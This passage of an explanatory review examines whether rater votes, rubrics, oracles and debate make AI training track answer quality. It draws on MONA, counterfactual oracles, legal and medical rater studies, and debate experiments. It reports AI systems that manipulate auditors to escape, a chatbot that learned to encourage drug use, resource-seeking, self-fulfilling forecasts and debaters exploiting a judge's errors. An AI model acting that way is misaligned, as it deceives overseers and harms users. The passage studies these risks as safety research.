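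Byrnes nevertheless thought that this was "much less bad" than a system that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend MONA along the same lines in a post about the paper. A single step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation than a long plan, and developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Rewards for distant outcomes also encourage a system to acquire money, influence or other resources useful for almost any goal. The three researchers expect deception within one step to result mostly in useless behaviour.

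This ranking of dangers is reasonable for highly capable agents doing long tasks, but it is less reassuring about chatbots that give advice. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, every conversation was a single exchange, and the chatbot still learned to encourage drug use, which is worse than useless. Small steps limit the harm one answer can do to one person, but a popular chatbot gives the same kind of answer to many people.

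Byrnes doubts the method mainly for two other reasons. He thinks a capable system could still develop goals that extend beyond the next audit, and that a system would achieve little if it did only what auditors can appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the second point. They cite a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts during the game but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

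### Scoring answers that nobody reads

By contrast, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, removed the reader from the scoring. An oracle, in their terms, is a very capable AI system that can only answer questions. It could still influence the world through what it tells its readers.

Their counterfactual oracle works by occasionally hiding an answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event in question, compares it with the prediction and gives a score. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

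$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's prediction and $S$ is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for an honest estimate. Since only unread answers can earn anything, a persuasive answer earns no more than a dull one with the same number in it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019)) draws this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, with the reward attached only to the second.

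Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with invented companies whose profits react to predictions. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, publishing a forecast of $x$ changes its profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6x$, so a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure makes it come true. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Its forecasts turn out wrong once published, but its training does not reward choosing a figure for its influence on investors.

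The design also suits warnings. If an oracle predicts a flood and people raise the river banks in time, scoring the prediction after people have read it would count it as a mistake. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want predictions of future risks to be self-defeating in this way. It also describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning.

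A preference vote can't work like this, because it exists only if somebody has read the answer. The counterfactual oracle needs a judge that the answer can't please or persuade, and a question whose answer that judge can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment. Unit tests can judge the median function, but a condolence letter gives a judge nothing to measure until someone reads it. An oracle scored this way also has no reason to be clear, because it gets the same reward for the right number whether or not its readers understand it.

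In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people still read the answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". This leaves hardly any room for persuasion. The score can even be a person's subjective opinion, provided she gives it after the outcome is known. For instance, if the oracle picks one research project from a list, the funders can support that project and a randomly chosen one, and later judge which did better.

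## Whether better reading conditions make votes track quality

Counterfactual oracles work only for questions whose answers someone can measure, so developers still depend on readers for most requests. But developers can change the conditions in which readers work. They can hire experts, replace the question "Which is better?" with a list of criteria, look up evidence for readers, pay readers for accuracy, or have a second AI system argue the other side. Researchers have tested each of these changes.

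### Votes against checklists

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, might stop raters from rewarding layout. If a rater must give one point for citing the right clause and another for naming the deadline, a friendly opening can't earn either point. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising an indemnification clause. The study recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks with rubrics that legal experts had written, and voted between pairs of answers to the other tasks.

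To compare the methods, the researchers needed a standard of quality that came from neither. They told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task, varying six qualities such as analytical depth, precision and completeness. They judged the method that recovered this intended order more often to be better.

| Measure | Pairwise votes | Rubric scores |
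|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer came out ahead (guessing gives 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The quick votes did far better than the slower rubric scoring, partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion ended in a tie. The rubrics therefore often gave no credit for whatever set the better answers apart. Other rubrics might do better, but even the ones tested record what the rater approved of, which votes don't.

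The timing suggests another explanation. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, the extra words alone take more than two minutes to read, which is longer than the median vote took. Each document appeared in two pairs, so a lawyer might already have read one of them, but many lawyers must have skimmed the documents.

### When the worse answer is longer

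In 99.3% of the pairs, the better answer was also the longer one, so a voter who always picked the longer answer would have scored far above the lawyers. Style control estimates the influence of length from existing votes, but Yang and colleagues changed the length. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the intermediate one until it was longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then voted again on a total of 300 pairs they had judged before.

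| Pair | Votes | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose the excellent answer when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the reversal, the lawyers chose the weaker answers slightly more often than the excellent ones. The researchers analysed the change with a simple model. Suppose that quality adds $Q$ points to the 50% expected by chance, while length adds $L$ points before the reversal and takes away the same number afterwards:

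$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Then $Q$ is 7.0 and $L$ is 13.3, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The model predicts that excellent answers would win only 57% of votes against weaker answers of the same length. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

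Yang and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't separate length bias from real quality, so the reversal is not a clean test of presentation. In law, a longer answer may cover more exceptions, and a weak answer rewritten at three times its length may have become a better one. In the original pairs, though, lawyers do seem to have responded to a quick cue. They picked the better answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they had been rewarding useful content in the extra pages, that share should have risen noticeably with the difference in length.

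### Doctors' votes and doctors' safety scores

Medical advice is a harder test of expert votes because a well-written mistake can injure someone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, who compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted any negative score as a failure, because it marked advice that could mislead or endanger a patient.

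The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for a model they call more conservative. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came second in the preference ranking, however, so voters had hardly overlooked it. Llama 3.3 is a better example, because it failed in only 6.8% of ratings and came second from last among the 12 models listed. Across those 12, the published preference scores and harmlessness failure rates have a correlation of about −0.06, which means that the ranking says almost nothing about safety. (The researchers give −0.61 for their own plot of the relationship, which the figures in their table don't reproduce.)

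These comparisons between models are weak evidence because the models were tested on different cases. Some models had to interpret images, including electrocardiograms, for which 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model could therefore look dangerous because its cases were harder.

The votes themselves give a clearer picture. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also scored both answers.

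| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians very rarely voted for an answer they considered less safe. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria, so something else decided the vote. That does no harm if the two answers are equally safe. The agreement between votes and scores may be partly an illusion, since a rater's general impression of an answer tends to influence the score on each criterion, which educational researchers call the halo effect. The clinicians' scores are also opinions, and nobody used the advice to treat a patient.

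Elhassan and colleagues investigated what else drives votes by predicting them from different sets of features. They measured the fit on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect prediction). Accuracy and harmlessness scores together reached 0.551, compared with 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, and 0.731 for all the features together. The two groups overlap heavily, since adding the second to the first improves the fit by only 0.18. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The surface group's small lead therefore doesn't show that presentation influenced votes more than substance did.

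Winning answers were generally longer than losing ones, and accuracy failures rose from 24.1% among short answers to 49.6% among long ones. The rank correlation between models' preference scores and their accuracy scores was 0.62 for short answers but 0.01 for long ones, so votes were least informative about accuracy where mistakes were most common. Longer answers may have come from harder cases, so length need not have caused the errors.

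### Evidence, verdicts and money

Expert voters are expensive, so developers would like to get better judgments from ordinary raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. Their raters judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate instead of voting between answers, so the judgments had a definite standard. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts for 1,918 sentences.

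Crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. An AI system that searched the web and checked the sentences was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran the system many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' majority verdict for those sentences and the AI system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

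The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI system's output for the low-confidence sentences. The table shows the accuracy of individual workers.

| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI verdict was right | Where the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
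| The same, with the AI system's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other columns) |

Seeing the AI system's verdict and reasoning helped workers most when the system was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the system was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Of the nine forms of assistance tested, only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because one such result in nine tries could easily be luck. A larger follow-up combined the AI system with workers who saw quotations and reached 91.3% on the full set, although those workers had more practice.

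An aid that helps beginners can make the same people less accurate once they have practice. In a later round, workers without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and workers who saw the AI system's full output, with its verdict and confidence, were significantly less accurate than workers without help.

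Paying workers for accuracy helped less. The researchers offered a bonus equal to a full hour's pay to workers who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Without assistance, accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did help on the sentences that the AI system had judged wrongly, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but workers who saw the system's reasoning and verdict were misled as much as before. Payment for accuracy hadn't protected the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues either. In both experiments, people who wanted to be right still lacked information they needed. Quotations from outside sources supply some of that information before the vote, and hindsight feedback supplies some of it after the event.

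### Two advisers instead of one

An opponent can also point out what an answer gets wrong or leaves out. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend rival answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the honest side should win more often.

In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't. According to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness raised accuracy further. This result seems to count against the worry about persuasive answers.

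This doesn't contradict the finding that persuasive answers can mislead, because debate makes both sides more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest debater leads by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale and so wins 55% of debates. If training adds 1.2 to the honest side's score and 0.8 to the dishonest side's, the lead grows to 0.6 and the honest side wins 65%. A single adviser who defends the wrong answer gains the same 0.8 but has no opponent to rebut the argument. A reader who had been equally likely to accept either answer would now accept the wrong one 69% of the time. Debate would do harm if training improved false arguments more than true ones.

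The evidence is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges most when they defended positions they agreed with, but sometimes produced more elaborate, higher-quality arguments when they argued against their own position. A rater who votes for the better-argued text could therefore favor a model that is arguing for a position it disagrees with.

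Carro and colleagues ran one of the largest tests with people. Across five experiments, they gave each of 507 participants one question about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life or supersonic airliners. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short exchange with or between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

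| What participants read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, who defended either statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the first improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related topics, but the third row (p = 1.0) does not support this. The single adviser represents ordinary RLHF supervision, and its result fits the earlier findings, since participants who heard one side did not become more accurate. Pooling several people's judgments in a weighted vote produced the largest gain, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate made people more accurate than a single adviser did at judging claims about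 COVID-19, even when they held strong prior beliefs.

Debate did not help in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Workers who saw two AI fact-checks, one for each verdict, were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than workers without help. The researchers note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that the workers had a lot of text to read. Another possible reason is that the AI system was worse than the workers on those sentences. Carro and colleagues cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters can judge the answers better than the judge can.

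Voting between two chatbot answers falls between the two experimental conditions. The voter sees a rival answer, as in a debate, but neither answer contains criticism of the other. Both may also have the same mistake, whereas in the experiments one side was always right.

### The rater's own condition

All of these changes concern what raters read or earn, but raters also bring their own mood and fatigue to the task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress may change which answers an annotator prefers. Earlier research mostly studied lasting differences between annotators, such as their beliefs and background, rather than changes in how the same person votes.

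Their argument starts with a simple mixture. Let $p_0$ be the share of votes an answer would win from raters who aren't under strain. If a fraction $f$ of the votes comes from raters under strain, and strain shifts their preference by $\delta$, the answer's recorded share is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the votes come from strained raters, and strain shifts their preference toward an answer by 15 percentage points, that answer wins 53% of the votes instead of 50%. A reward model that fits this share gives the answer an extra 0.12 points of reward. In the training formula from the previous section, with $\beta$ at 4, that multiplies its odds against its rival by about 1.6.

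Collecting more votes doesn't remove the shift, because it goes in the same direction each time. Shared working conditions can also lead raters to make similar errors. In an illustration with assumed numbers, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement that comes from shared errors would then look like reliability.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and delay practical advice. If so, models trained on these raters' votes should show this pattern mainly when users write about distress, and hardly at all when they ask factual questions. They propose testing models on 200 prompts in four categories, measuring, for example, how early each answer validates the user's feelings and how much advice it gives. A pilot would use three successive training stages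 of Tulu 3, an openly available model.

This test could detect the pattern but not its cause, since a company may simply want a warm chatbot. Finding the cause would require controlled experiments on raters, or records of what individual raters had read and for how long, which companies don't publish. The direct evidence that annotators work under psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the size of any effect on models is unknown. For now, this is a testable hypothesis supported by illustrative arithmetic.

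### When the reader is a language model

A language model that grades answers doesn't get tired or upset, and it can read every word of a long document in seconds. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was also more accurate than the average crowd worker. But the score a grader gives still depends on how it processes the text, so one answer can score higher than another without being better, as GPT-4's strong preference for length and formatting suggests.

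Model graders resemble people in some respects. Yang and colleagues had eight of them judge the legal documents, and all eight chose the higher-level answer more often when they compared pairs than when they applied a rubric. This may not be good evidence of legal judgment, since the better document was nearly always the longer one. The models' rankings also differed from the lawyers'. For pairwise votes, the average rank correlation with the lawyers was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The more capable model therefore matched the lawyers less closely, although these correlations are coarse because each task had only three quality levels.

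Debate affects model judges less predictably than people. In one set of tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change could be due to chance (p = 0.068). These models usually knew the right answer beforehand, so the debate had more opportunity to mislead them than to mislead the human participants. No method of combining several model judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. In the fact-checking study, however, combining several crowd workers' verdicts raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Combining verdicts cancels mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but similar models are likely to make the same mistakes.

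Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss a case before deciding. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. On more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

A model grader can also pass on the preferences of earlier human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose Tulu 3 for their pilot partly because its preference training used GPT-4o's judgments of newly generated pairs of answers. If GPT-4o had learned from its own raters to favour immediate emotional support, those judgments could have taught Tulu 3 the same preference.

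A model trained on a grader's judgments can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two recent experiments that used debate as a training method. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker language model as the judge and found that accuracy in mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.
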